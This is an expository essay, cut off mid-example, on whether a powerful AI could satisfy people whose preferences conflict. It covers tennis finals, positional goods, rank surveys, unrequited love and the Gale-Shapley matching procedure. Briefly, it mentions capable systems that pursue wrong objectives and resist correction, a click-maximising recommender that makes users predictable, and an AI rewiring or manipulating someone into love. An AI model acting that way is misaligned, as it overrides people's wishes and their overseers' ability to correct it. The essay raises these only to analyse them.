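# Can an AI satisfy everyone's preferences when people want incompatible things?

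## What would it mean for an AI to satisfy everyone?

One of the main aims researchers have proposed for artificial intelligence (AI) is to satisfy people's preferences, that is, to help them get what they want. This is hard to do when people want things that cannot all happen, or things that only another person can give.

Carla and Dana have both trained for years to win the same tennis tournament, and they are now facing each other in the final. A tennis final can't end in a draw, so one of them will lose. In another case, Ana loves Ben and wants him to love her back. Ben is fond of her and would like to stay friends, but he doesn't love her, and nothing she has said or done has changed that.

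Suppose an AI shares human values, in the sense that it aims at what matters to these four people and does not merely carry out commands. It understands each of them perfectly and has enormous power over the physical world. It does not deceive anyone (cause or sustain a belief it knows to be false) or manipulate anyone (change what they believe, feel or want by means that bypass or exploit their judgement). Whether this AI could satisfy Carla, Dana, Ana and Ben depends a good deal on what "satisfy" means.

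### Preference, satisfaction and felt satisfaction

A person has a preference when they want one state of affairs more than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, so Carla can prefer her own victory without believing that the world would be better for it. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas a desire, strictly speaking, evaluates one thing on its own. Writers on well-being mostly use "preference" and "desire" interchangeably, and the difference rarely matters in cases like these.

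The objects of people's preferences matter more. Economists usually speak of preferences between bundles of goods, whereas most philosophers speak of preferences between propositions, which can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the weakness of the economists' habit with a person choosing between wood and bricks, whose choice depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter. Similarly, a machine could cast a second trophy in an afternoon, but Carla wants a trophy less than she wants it to be true that she won.

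Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who advocates building machines around human preferences, uses an even broader notion. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) takes human objectives to be preferences among lotteries over complete futures. A person ranks whole courses the world might take, and gambles between them, not just isolated results. Ana may rank a future in which Ben comes to love her above the present, but rank the present above a future in which someone has drugged him into it.

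A preference is satisfied when what the person wants is actually the case. The philosopher Chris Heathwood adds in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) that, on standard accounts, the person need not know about it or feel anything. Felt satisfaction is the experience of having got what one wanted, which a person can have even without getting it.

An example in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (Forrester, 2023) shows the difference between having a desire satisfied and feeling satisfied. An author under a repressive regime works for years on a manuscript and wants above all for people in his field to read it. A confidant smuggles it abroad and publishes it to great acclaim, but the author never finds out. His desire is satisfied without his feeling it. If the confidant instead lost the manuscript at the border and sent back invented reviews, the author would feel satisfied even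 though his desire had not been met.

Philosophers disagree about whether a satisfied desire does a person any good if they never learn of it. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a supposedly fatal disease, strongly wanting him to be cured, and never learning that he later was. Parfit found it implausible that the cure made his own life go better. Forrester concludes from such cases that people benefit from a satisfied desire only while they are aware that it is satisfied. But Heathwood reports the intuition that a spouse's affair harms the betrayed partner even if the partner never finds out and nothing else in their life changes. If so, facts outside our awareness can make our lives go worse, and presumably better too. This dispute about what is good for people doesn't affect the definition of satisfaction, since everyone involved agrees that the smuggled manuscript gave its author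 what he wanted.

### Why preferences became a target for machines

The idea of preferences came to AI from economics. Economists once largely agreed that people act in pursuit of pleasure, but in the early twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Ranking options requires less information, since one can learn that a person prefers tea to coffee without knowing how much pleasure either brings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is how preference replaced pleasure as a basic concept in the social sciences.

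There was also a moral argument from the economist John Harsanyi, who defended a principle he called preference autonomy. In deciding what is good for someone, he wrote, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences" (quoted in Heathwood). Many people find this attractive because the alternative looks like paternalism, and because it is hard to see how a person benefits from being given things she will never care about.

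For machines there is also a more practical reason. Engineers have traditionally built AI systems to pursue objectives that people write down, and people are bad at writing them down. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and in stories about genies, Russell notes, the third wish is always used to undo the first two. His modern example, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is a system that selects social media content to maximise clicks. It will learn to make its users more predictable, because predictable users click more reliably. More capable systems make such errors worse, since they pursue the wrong objective more effectively and may resist correction. Russell proposes that machines pursue our objectives, "whatever they are", instead of fixed objectives of their own.

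In his book *Human Compatible* (2019) he sets out three principles for machines of this kind:

- The machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences".
- At the outset, the machine does not know for certain what people prefer.
- Its evidence about this comes, ultimately, from how people behave.

Russell and his colleagues model the arrangement as an "assistance game" between a person and a robot. Both players receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what determines it. The robot starts with a probability distribution over what the person might want and updates it by watching what the person does, including requests and commands. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to defer to the person. A person reaching for the off switch is evidence that the robot was about to do something the person would dislike, so a robot that aims only to satisfy the person's preferences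 has no incentive to stop them.

The AI in the two cases above has already got past most of this, because it knows what Carla, Dana, Ana and Ben want and has nothing left to learn from their behaviour. It still has to maximise the realisation of human preferences, and the difficulty is that it has four people's preferences to consider. Russell lists among the open problems for his approach how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person, including people who want to outrank each other.

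Developers of today's language models use preferences in a simpler way. They first train a model to predict text, which produces something closer to a document generator than an assistant. They then show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people will favour, and they adjust the language model until its answers score well. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes this process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the dominant method of alignment, although some developers also use feedback from other AI models. The paper points out that a choice between two responses records neither the reason for the choice nor the strength of the preference, and that developers usually average everyone's choices into one reward model.

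Russell's machine and the averaged reward model share an outlook that is common in AI alignment. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it dominates the field's theory and practice. They call it preferentism, the view that preferences represent human values well and that AI should be aligned to them, and they reject it. For a system that serves several people, they take the preferentist position to be that it should maximise the satisfaction of those people's aggregate preferences. A system could do this and still leave some people's preferences unsatisfied.

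### Three readings of "satisfy everyone"

A promise that an AI will satisfy everyone could mean that it will meet every preference of every person.

The promise could also mean making total satisfaction as high as possible. The machine gives each possible outcome a number for each person, based on how strongly that person wants it, and picks the outcome with the highest sum. Say that winning is worth *c* to Carla and *d* to Dana, and that losing is worth nothing to either. Only one of them can win, so the highest possible total is the larger of *c* and *d*, not *c* + *d*. Both people's preferences count in this calculation, but the loser gets nothing. The calculation also assumes that Carla's and Dana's numbers are on the same scale, which is a large assumption because a ranking of options does not provide one.

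In BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell gives a comic example of an altruistic robot. Harriet comes home starving after missing lunch and asks her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, tells her to cook for herself, and leaves. Robbie may well have increased total preference satisfaction, but he left Harriet, who paid a small fortune for him, without dinner.

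On a third reading, satisfying everyone means making everyone *feel* satisfied. This can differ completely from the other two. Forrester describes a person whose desires are all satisfied but who believes, on excellent but misleading evidence, that none are, and another whose desires are all frustrated but who believes they have all come true. An AI that aimed to meet every preference would help only the second person, who is already content, while one that aimed at feelings would help only the first, who is miserable.

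The finalists and Ana are a problem first for the reading on which satisfying everyone means meeting every preference. That promise fails as soon as one preference goes unmet, and Carla and Dana cannot both win the tennis final. An AI could still aim for the highest total preference satisfaction, because a highest total exists even when somebody loses. It could also, at least in theory, aim to make everyone feel satisfied, since both players could feel like champions if each believed she had won. These readings are easy to confuse. When there is more than one person to serve, maximising the realisation of human preferences means only reaching the best available total, though it sounds like leaving nobody disappointed.

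### Three sources of conflict

A set of preferences is jointly satisfiable if some possible state of the world satisfies them all. This is a property of the whole set. If three people each want a seat in a two-seat car, any two of them can have one, but all three cannot. Joint satisfiability also depends on what counts as possible. A state of the world may be out of reach because nobody can afford it or because it contradicts itself. Other states are coherent but depend on how someone freely responds.

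Scarcity is the most familiar source of conflict, and greater wealth could remove a lot of it. If two families want a decent house and there is only one, a richer society can build another. Russell estimates that raising everyone to a living standard at the 88th percentile in the United States would require an almost tenfold rise in world output, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. The last tenfold rise in output per person took from 1820 to 2010. He thinks general-purpose AI could produce the next one just by using existing technology more effectively and at greater scale. But he expects some things, including land and human attention, to stay scarce and become relatively more expensive.

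Some disagreements about AI itself come from this removable kind of scarcity. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries said they wanted from a language model. Of these, 49% asked for truthfulness, but most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Some people wanted a human-like model, while others rejected the idea. Those two groups conflict if they must share one model, but not if each can have its own. Respondents also disagreed about safety restrictions, which is harder to resolve because people who want restrictions may want them on other people's models too.

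In the tennis final, the two preferences are logically incompatible. If Carla wins, Dana does not, so no amount of money or intelligence could give both of them a victory. First place is a positional good, meaning that its value to the holder depends on rank relative to others, but preferences can also be incompatible where no ranking is involved, as when a sister wants the family home sold and her brother wants it kept. One person's preferences can also conflict over time. Heathwood considers someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his 40th birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. An AI could not satisfy every preference he ever had about that day.

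Ana's and Ben's preferences, unlike the finalists', are jointly satisfiable. There is a possible world in which Ben loves Ana, and since all he wants is to stay friends, that world could satisfy him too. Ana also doesn't lack any resource that a richer society could supply. Her wish depends on Ben's will, in the broad sense of what he comes to feel and choose for himself. If Ben also wanted to spend his life with someone else, their preferences might be logically incompatible as well, but Ana's wish would depend on his will either way.

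Real disputes tend to mix these sources. In the tennis final, Carla and Dana are also playing for prize money, and a rich enough AI could pay the loser as much as the winner. But only one of them can win the title. Each may also hope that the crowd will love her, which is up to the crowd.

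## Why can two people not both come first?

Carla and Dana cannot both win the final, and the same reasoning applies to a contest of any size. Suppose *n* people enter and each wants to be the sole winner. If two of them won, neither would be the sole winner. So at least *n* − 1 of them will not get what they want, whatever resources are available. A Grand Slam singles draw starts with 128 players, so at least 127 of them will not win the title.

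Two people can't both be the sole winner, but they can tie for first. At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, the high jumpers Mutaz Barshim and Gianmarco Tamberi finished level and agreed to share the gold medal instead of holding a jump-off. If each man wanted only that nobody finish above him, both got what they wanted. In principle every athlete could tie for first, but then anyone who wanted to beat even one rival would be disappointed. Milder preferences about rank can conflict too. Without ties, only ten people in a hundred can finish in the top ten, and one person has to come last.

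Many other preferences about the same events have no such limit. Every runner in a marathon could finish in under three hours, and any number of people could own a fine boat. A runner who is fast enough will beat three hours however the others run, but she comes first only if they are all slower. One person can have both kinds of preference. Carla and Dana may also each want to play the best tennis of their lives in the final, and both could do so in the same match.

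### Goetz's two AIs and Bostrom's two yachts

In 2010 the writer Phil Goetz used this difference to argue that some human values are much harder for an AI to serve than others. He says a person values something non-positionally when they value it for its own properties, and positionally when they value it for its rank among things of the same kind. For example, one collector happily spends his evenings alone with his antique cars, while another enjoys her Fabergé eggs only when she can show them to someone, preferably someone who owns slightly worse ones.

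Goetz then imagined two "friendly" AIs, meaning AIs built to be good for people. One serves people with non-positional values, and its task is hard because it must work out what they want and then produce it. The other serves people who want to be considered better than everyone else. Goetz called its task impossible, because it can hardly raise one person's status without lowering somebody else's. The only solutions he could think of were not very serious. The AI might send people on journeys near the speed of light, timed so that their spells at the top felt longer than their spells at the bottom. Or it might leave only one man and one woman alive, each the best of their sex.

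Goetz's argument is sound for people who want to be on top, though the second AI could still aim for the highest total satisfaction. But Goetz took his examples from the memoirs of Hollywood celebrities, who are not typical people, and he accepted that no real person has values of only one kind.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where technology is so advanced that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In an interview for Clearer Thinking, *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), he illustrated the same limit with two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one owns a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to add more than ten metres to get back in front. Economic growth can make both yachts longer, but at any moment at most one of them is the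 biggest. Bostrom therefore does not define a solved world as one in which all preferences are satisfied. He says some people would still want more than they had, even if they could no longer get it by working.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom makes too little of this. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he says that even near-total control over matter would not provide positional goods, such as being first in a contest, or control over other people. He argues from evolution that these limits would keep the world far from "solved" in a wide range of circumstances. Evolutionary pressure requires only heritable traits that affect how fast things reproduce. The first advanced AI that can copy itself and pass on a stable design will start a lineage, and a lineage whose members multiply faster than they die will grow exponentially. Resources are finite,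 even for a civilisation that spreads at nearly the speed of light and captures nearly all the energy it reaches. So anyone who wants to turn a mountain into candy will face thousands of other superintelligences with different plans for it.

Schwitzgebel does not predict that this competition would be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. He allows that some futures might avoid it, but guesses that they would be unstable, because a single lineage that multiplied without limit would restart the competition. Much of his argument depends on that guess. A sufficiently powerful AI might be able to stop such lineages permanently, which would make the mountain easier to share. But his evolutionary argument is mostly about scarce resources, and the tennis final would have only one winner even if resources were plentiful.

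### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for something broader than prizes for coming first, but he never defined it clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs the idea as scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes, suburban land and leadership jobs. Ordinary goods are scarce too, but technology lets us keep making more of them.

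The supply of a good can be fixed for different reasons, and a powerful AI could do more about some of them than others. Some limits are physical, such as the amount of seafront, which an AI with enough machinery could increase by building islands. Other goods spoil when too many people use them. An "undiscovered" tourist destination loses that appeal once enough tourists find it, even if the beach is as beautiful as ever. People enjoy status symbols because few others have them, so an AI that gave one to everybody would destroy what people enjoyed about them.

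A house by the sea is positional in Hirsch's sense even if its owner just likes swimming. First place is positional in a stricter sense, because the winner values the rank itself. The economist Robert Frank, whose definition most economists now follow, calls a good positional when its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. Frank says the number of top places is "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic" (quoted in Tyssedal). An AI might find a way around a shortage of coastline, but it could not increase the number of top places.

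Hirsch expected positional goods to matter more as societies grew richer. Once people have enough food, clothing and shelter, they start to want, and compete for, things that economic growth cannot make more plentiful. Suppose a crowd of applicants wants three attractive jobs. The jobs go to the three best qualified, so everyone has a reason to spend another year in education. If they all do, there are still only three jobs and the ranking may be unchanged, but everyone has given up a year. *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (Shaharit, 2016) takes its title from Hirsch's image for this. He described such competition as a zero-sum game, in which one person's gain is another's loss. Tyssedal points out that the competition is strictly zero-sum only when the supply cannot grow at all, and that the wasted effort often makes the result worse than zero-sum.

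An AI could reduce the waste by helping the applicants agree that nobody will do the extra year. The same three people would get the jobs, and everyone would save a year. But the AI could not turn three top jobs into a hundred. Greater abundance may even make more of people's wishes competitive in this way. Bostrom says that people have already spent much of their growing wealth trying to outdo each other. He suggests that in a solved world they could find purpose in games by setting themselves arbitrary goals, as golfers do. Golfers can enjoy a round without competing, but many also want to beat the other players.

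### How much do people care about rank?

Researchers usually test this by asking people to choose between two imaginary worlds. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) offered one in which you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000, and another in which you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health answered the twelve-question survey, and 48% preferred the first world, where their income would be lower but their standing higher.

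People at a school of public health are an unusual sample, and later researchers have tried the same design on broader ones. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) surveyed 1,552 people in Germany online. For income, respondents could choose between earning €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000 and earning €4,000 while others earned €6,000, or say that they had no preference. The higher standing was chosen by 32.8% for income, 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. About half preferred more leisure even if others had more still. For their own child's IQ, more people chose a child who was ahead of others than a child who had a higher IQ but was behind them.

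Behringer and colleagues also tested whether these answers reflect an interest in comparison. People who said they compared themselves with others more often were more likely to choose the higher standing on every item except debt. The link mostly held when the researchers controlled for other explanations, such as dissatisfaction with one's income or a belief in hard work, though it became insignificant for leisure. They suspect the income figure understates how much people care about rank, since people who are short of money have good reason to take the larger sum.

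Hypothetical choices are weak evidence of what people would really give up, because respondents lose nothing whichever world they pick. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers structure the survey and on how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. It is also hard to tell whether people want rank for its own sake. Someone with no interest in status might still prefer to be richer than others because the richest bidder gets the house by the sea. Behringer and colleagues told respondents that prices would be the same in both worlds, but doubt that people can completely set aside their own circumstances when answering.

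These surveys also don't show how many people share Carla's wish to beat everyone. Respondents who choose the higher standing are choosing to be ahead of the average, which is less demanding because many people can do it at once. Up to half of a population could earn twice the average income, although the other half would then have to earn nothing. The surveys suggest that a sizeable minority would accept less to be ahead of others, at least hypothetically.

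Erzo Luttmer (2005) studied how people's actual standing relates to how they feel by matching Americans' reports of their own happiness to average earnings where they lived. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings went with about as large a drop in well-being as a similar fall in one's own income.

University of Leeds' *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* describes how Edika Quispe-Torreblanca, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and Gordon Brown later used data on more than 90,000 people in 109 countries to test whether well-being depends on how much people earn, how far they fall behind others, or how many people earn more than they do. This is difficult to settle within one country, where income and income rank rise and fall almost perfectly together. Comparing countries helps because an income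 that is high in one may be low in another. The number of people who earn more than you was the best predictor of well-being, according to University of Oxford's *Income rank predicts wellbeing worldwide, but social capital can buffer its effects* (2026).

These studies find associations, which may arise partly because happier people earn more. An experiment by Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025), reported in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, gets closer to cause and effect. The researchers told a representative sample of mid-career Finns where their income ranked within one of several randomly assigned groups. Learning their rank had a strong effect on people's satisfaction with their income and a weaker one on their satisfaction with their lives. The effect was strong for comparisons with a narrow group, but weak and statistically insignificant for comparisons with the whole country.

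This evidence is about feelings, and a preference can go unmet without anyone feeling worse. But it does suggest that ordinary people wish for rank too, not just billionaires and film stars.

### Could everyone win something?

If a contest can have only one winner, one possible solution is to hold more contests. There could be a best pianist, a best cook and a best rose grower, and with enough categories everyone might come first in something.

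If 100 people all enter the same 100 contests, each of them can win one. Suppose person 1 wins contest 1, comes second in contest 2, and so on down to last place in contest 100. Person 2 wins contest 2, comes second in contest 3, and so on until they come last in contest 1. The others follow the same pattern, each starting one contest later than the person before. Everyone then wins exactly once and comes last exactly once, so if each person wants only to be the best at something, all 100 get what they want. This works even better if people care about different things, so that the pianist wants to win at the piano and has no interest in roses.

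Having a contest for each person stops working as soon as people want to win the same one. If all 100 want to win the tennis, 99 will fail, whatever else they have won. In general, the number of people who can win the contest they care about is at most the number of different contests that people care about. If each person picks a favourite at random from the 100 contests, some contests will attract several people and others nobody, and on average only about 63 will be anyone's favourite. At least 37 people will then typically be disappointed, even though there are enough contests for everyone to win one. Real ambitions tend to cluster more than random ones, since far more people dream of winning Wimbledon than of winning at an obscure sport.

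Extra contests don't help people who want to rank highest overall either. In the pattern above, everyone's average rank is 50.5, so all 100 tie. Any change that moves one person up must move someone else down, because the places in each contest add up to the same total. People are also likely to rank the contests themselves. The tennis champion will probably get more attention than the champion of contest 87, and Russell expects human attention to stay scarce even in a very rich world.

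The Finnish experiment gives the reply some support. If people mostly compare themselves with a narrow group, their rank in that group may matter more to them than their rank in society as a whole, and an AI could help people find groups in which they do well. But only one person can come first in each group, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that people care a good deal about their rank even in a small group. An AI could instead fill the lower ranks with artificial rivals, but whether beating them would satisfy someone depends on whether that person wants real opponents.

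### Do people want respect instead of rank?

Another reply is that people who chase status really want respect, or to feel that they matter, rather than to be above others. They pursue rank because that is how they have learned to get what they want. Everyone in a village can respect everyone else, so one person can gain respect without a neighbour losing any.

The 109-country study offers some evidence for this. It found that the link between income rank and well-being was considerably weaker in places with strong civic and community life. Perhaps people there get from their neighbours some of the respect that people elsewhere get only by being richer than others. If so, an AI that helped communities to flourish could reduce the demand for rank without raising anyone's rank. But the finding doesn't show that respect is all people wanted. The link was weaker in those places but still present,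 and people who feel fine about their position may still wish it were higher.

Respect can also become positional. Behringer and colleagues' measure of social comparison included a statement about comparing one's own recognition and popularity with other people's. Someone who wants to be respected can have that along with everyone else, but two people can't both be the most respected person in the village. Goetz rejected the general claim that people who want status must really want something else, because some keep seeking it when they could use what they have to get other things.

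The reply is easier to judge one person at a time. Suppose Carla knew that, win or lose, she would get the same prize money and the same respect from the people whose opinions she cares about. If she then stopped minding about the result, respect was what she had wanted, and Dana could have it too. If she still wanted to win, the AI still could not satisfy them both. Even if Carla wanted only respect, the AI could not give it to her itself, because the respect she wants has to come from other people.

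## Why can an AI not simply give someone the love they want?

Carla and Dana cannot both win, but Ben could come to love Ana. His brain is part of the physical world, so a very powerful AI could presumably change it overnight to make him love her. The obstacles are what Ben wants, what the AI would have to do to him, and perhaps what Ana wants, since she might not want love produced that way.

### What does Ben want?

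Ben's wish to stay friends leaves open how he feels about the prospect of loving Ana, and the problem changes with the answer.

Ben may want *not* to love Ana, perhaps because he has taken religious vows or is still grieving for his wife. Ana wants him to love her, so no possible world satisfies both preferences. The AI could still make him love her, because people can love against their wishes. In *Loving People For Who They Are*, the philosopher Sara Protasi describes Luvell, a gay man in a community that rejects homosexuality. He is in love with his best friend Belo, who is heterosexual and happily married, and he is horrified by his feelings. If the AI gave Ben a love like Luvell's, it would satisfy Ana's preference by frustrating Ben's.

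Ben may instead be indifferent to whether he comes to love her, in which case the two preferences are compatible. But someone who doesn't care about an outcome may still care how it comes about. A man who doesn't mind whether he spends the weekend in Lisbon or Porto will still object if somebody drugs him and drives him to Porto. If preferences range over whole futures, as Russell proposes, Ben very probably prefers the futures in which a machine leaves him alone to those in which it rewires him overnight.

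The AI could still try honest means, such as finding Ben a job in Ana's city, giving them both more free time, or telling Ben things about Ana that she would be glad for him to know. How much this helps depends on why he doesn't love her. In *Unrequited love among young Filipino gay men*, 11 men in focus groups often attributed their unrequited love to mismatches in availability, sexual orientation, relationship goals or personality. An AI could help if Ben is unavailable because he works nights, but free evenings will make no difference if he isn't attracted to women. Even with no obvious obstacle, he might enjoy a year in Ana's company and still not love her.

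An AI that understood Ben perfectly might know which true remarks, on which evening, would make him fall in love with Ana, though such remarks may not exist. If they do, it is hard to say whether using them would be manipulation. It seems acceptable if the remarks help Ben notice something about Ana that he had missed, but much less acceptable if they work because he is lonely that evening and would cling to anyone. One rough test is whether the plan would still work if Ben knew about it.

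Finally, Ana may have a rival. Suppose Elena loves Ben too, and each woman wants to be the only person he loves. As in the tennis final, at most one of them can get her wish. If they didn't mind sharing his love, Ben could in principle love them both.

### Would Ana want a love that the AI had produced?

Suppose Ben agrees to let the AI make him love Ana because he is fond of her and hates to see her unhappy. Nobody has overridden his wishes, but Ana might still not have what she wanted.

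Jean-Paul Sartre argued in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that a person who wants to be loved does not want to own an automaton. If we convince a lover that his beloved's passion is only the product of psychological causes, he will feel that it is worth less. Sartre found Tristan and Isolde less interesting because a potion makes them fall in love.

If Sartre is right, part of what Ana wants is for Ben to love her of his own accord. You can get an apology by demanding one, but you can't get an unprompted apology that way. Similarly, the AI could make Ben love her, but however powerful it was, it could not make him love her of his own accord.

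But "freely given" love can't just mean chosen love, because people rarely decide to fall in love. Sartre noticed this too, and thought a lover would be just as unhappy with a partner who stayed only out of loyalty to a promise. He concluded that the lover wants the other person to be free and also wants them to use that freedom to bind themselves, which is contradictory. On that view, Ana wouldn't be fully satisfied even if Ben had a spontaneous change of heart. This seems too pessimistic, since plenty of people are content with a partner who could leave and doesn't.

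A more modest account is that Ana wants Ben's love to be his own response to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes loving someone as, roughly, caring about them as the person they are. Philosophers have explained this kind of caring in different ways, which imply different problems with love produced by the AI.

In "Love's Bond" (1989), Robert Nozick described romantic love as the desire to form a "we" with a particular person who, one hopes, wants the same. The partners pool their well-being and give up some of their right to make decisions alone. Nozick thought that each wants to possess the other completely but also needs the other to stay independent, because a subservient person would make a poor partner. This is a good objection to redesigning Ben entirely to suit Ana. It is weaker if the AI changes only his feelings for her, since he might still disagree with her about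 politics and holidays as much as before.

David Velleman argues in "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999) that love is a vivid awareness of another person's value that disarms our emotional defences against them. On this view, a drug that lowered Ben's defences without helping him see Ana's value would produce only something that felt like love. A drug that helped him see her more clearly would aid his perception, much as glasses do. Velleman thinks that every person has the kind of value that makes love appropriate, but that nobody has to respond to it with love, so Ben isn't making a mistake by not loving Ana.

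Niko Kolodny argued in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) that to love someone is to value one's relationship with them, and that the relationship justifies the love. As Protasi explains, he also thinks that different relationships call for different kinds of love. Ben's friendship with Ana would give him reasons to love her as a friend, but not romantically. If he woke up in love with her, his love would lack justification, at least until they had been a couple for a while.

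### Does it matter how a love began?

The opposing view is that the cause of a love doesn't determine its worth. Every love has causes that the lover did not choose, and many of them are trivial. Finkel and Baumeister, in *Attraction and Rejection*, point out that someone might reject you just because you smell a bit like their mother or talk like their ex-partner. Equally trivial things, such as being seated together at a dinner, presumably help to bring couples together, and few people think less of a marriage because it began that way.

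Harry Frankfurt went further and argued that love neither has nor needs reasons. In his view, people become valuable to us because we love them, and our love is not a response to value we have already recognised. If so, Ben's new love would be no worse for lacking a justification. Bagley, in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, rejects views of this kind because they do not allow for love sometimes being irrational. *What can we learn about romantic love from Harry Frankfurt's account* objects that Frankfurt leaves out reciprocity, which many people value in love. Frankfurt, however, did not regard romantic love as a good example of what he meant.

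A love can also acquire reasons that it lacked at the start. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Helena loves Demetrius, who is pursuing Hermia. A fairy king puts magic juice on Demetrius's eyes, and he wakes up in love with Helena. The fairies never lift the spell from him. He marries Helena at the end, and audiences generally take this as a happy ending. If they then spent thirty years together and raised children, it would be strange to insist that he had never really loved her. Kolodny could say that the marriage had by then given him reasons to love her.

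The opposing view is persuasive about what a love is worth, but Ana's preference could go unmet even if the love were worth a great deal. If she wants Ben to have come to love her by himself, and he didn't, thirty good years would not change that. A seating plan doesn't raise this problem, because it only puts two people next to each other and leaves them to like or dislike each other.

The AI could find out which kind of wish Ana has by asking how she would feel if she knew exactly how Ben's love came about. If she would be glad to have his love however it came about, and Ben has agreed, the AI could satisfy her. If knowing would spoil it, Ben's own response was part of what she wanted. People probably differ on this. The evidence that most would feel as Sartre expected comes largely from philosophers' reactions to imaginary cases, and their reactions may not be typical.

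### How common is unrequited love?

Ana's situation is common. Psychologists asked 318 American high school and university students, aged 14 to 63 but mostly young, to list every love they had experienced in the previous two years. Most (88%) had experienced some form of unrequited love, and 70% had experienced a love equal on both sides. On average, students listed 3.82 unrequited loves and 0.84 equal ones.

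These figures make unrequited love look more than four times as common, but the psychologists defined it broadly, including crushes on film stars, unspoken crushes on acquaintances, longing for an ex, and relationships in which one partner loved the other more. Without the film stars and other distant idols, the ratio is still about three and a half to one. Ana's situation, pursuing someone without success, was less common, reported by 36% of the students.

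Other researchers found a smaller gap. Among people with an average age of 23, men recalled more unrequited loves than mutual ones (3.06 against 2.26), while women recalled fewer (1.62 against 2.50). The totals depend heavily on what researchers ask people to count.

The students also rated the strength of their feelings from 1 to 7. Equal love averaged 6.36, longing for a former partner 6.12, and unsuccessful pursuit 5.54. In a further survey of 404 students, those whose love was unrequited felt less fulfilled and more inferior than those in equal love, but did not think about the other person any more obsessively. These results go against the popular idea that love is strongest when it is not returned.

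The person who doesn't return the love often has a bad time too. Wotman, Stillwell and Baumeister (1993), in *Unrequited love*, compared accounts written from both sides. Would-be lovers remembered a mix of happy and intensely painful feelings, whereas the feelings of the people who had rejected them were more uniformly negative. Pearce (2015), in *Skin-deep*, reports that 70% of rejectors and 44% of would-be lovers had negative emotions, while 57% of rejectors and 98% of would-be lovers had positive ones. These are memories, and would-be lovers may have felt worse at the time. Baumeister and Wotman, in *Breaking Hearts*, explain the difference by what each side stood to gain. The would-be lover took a big risk for a chance at great happiness, but the rejector could expect only trouble.

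The two sides also disagreed about what had happened. Would-be lovers tended to believe that the attraction had been mutual and that the other person had led them on and never clearly turned them down. Rejectors believed they had done nothing wrong but felt guilty about hurting someone, and many found the would-be lover's persistence intrusive. Rejectors' excuses may add to the confusion. Finkel and Baumeister describe a study by Valerie Folkes (1982) in which women explained why they had refused a date. A woman might tell the man she was busy that night when she found him unattractive.

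An honest AI could prevent some of this misery. It could encourage Ben to be clear with Ana and refuse to raise her hopes when she asks what his last message meant. She would then know how he felt, though she would still want him to love her.

### Could an AI find everyone a match?

If so many people love someone who doesn't love them back, an AI might try to pair people up better. To see how far this could go, suppose *n* men and *n* women each rank everyone of the other sex independently and at random. The luckiest couples are those who rank each other first.

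Any particular man ranks any particular woman first with probability 1/*n*, and she ranks him first with the same probability, so both happen with probability (1/*n*)². There are *n*² possible couples, so on average *n*² × (1/*n*)² = 1 couple will rank each other first, whether there are ten people on each side or a million. A larger group has more possible couples, but each person's favourite also has more people to choose from. In a large group, there is about a 37% chance that no couple will rank each other first.

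Most people will therefore have to settle for someone other than their first choice. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure for pairing people off that takes account of the whole of everyone's ranking. Here is an example with three men and three women:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | Uma | Vera | Wendy |
| Quentin | Uma | Vera | Wendy |
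| Raj | Vera | Uma | Wendy |
| Uma | Raj | Paul | Quentin |
| Vera | Paul | Quentin | Raj |
| Wendy | Raj | Paul | Quentin |

The men propose in order of preference, and each woman provisionally keeps the best offer she has had so far.

1. Paul and Quentin propose to Uma, and Raj proposes to Vera. Uma keeps Paul and turns Quentin down. Vera keeps Raj.
2. Quentin proposes to Vera, who prefers him to Raj and lets Raj go.
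3. Raj proposes to Uma, who prefers him to Paul and lets Paul go.
4. Paul proposes to Vera, who prefers him to Quentin and lets Quentin go.
5. Quentin proposes to Wendy, who has no other offer, and the procedure ends.

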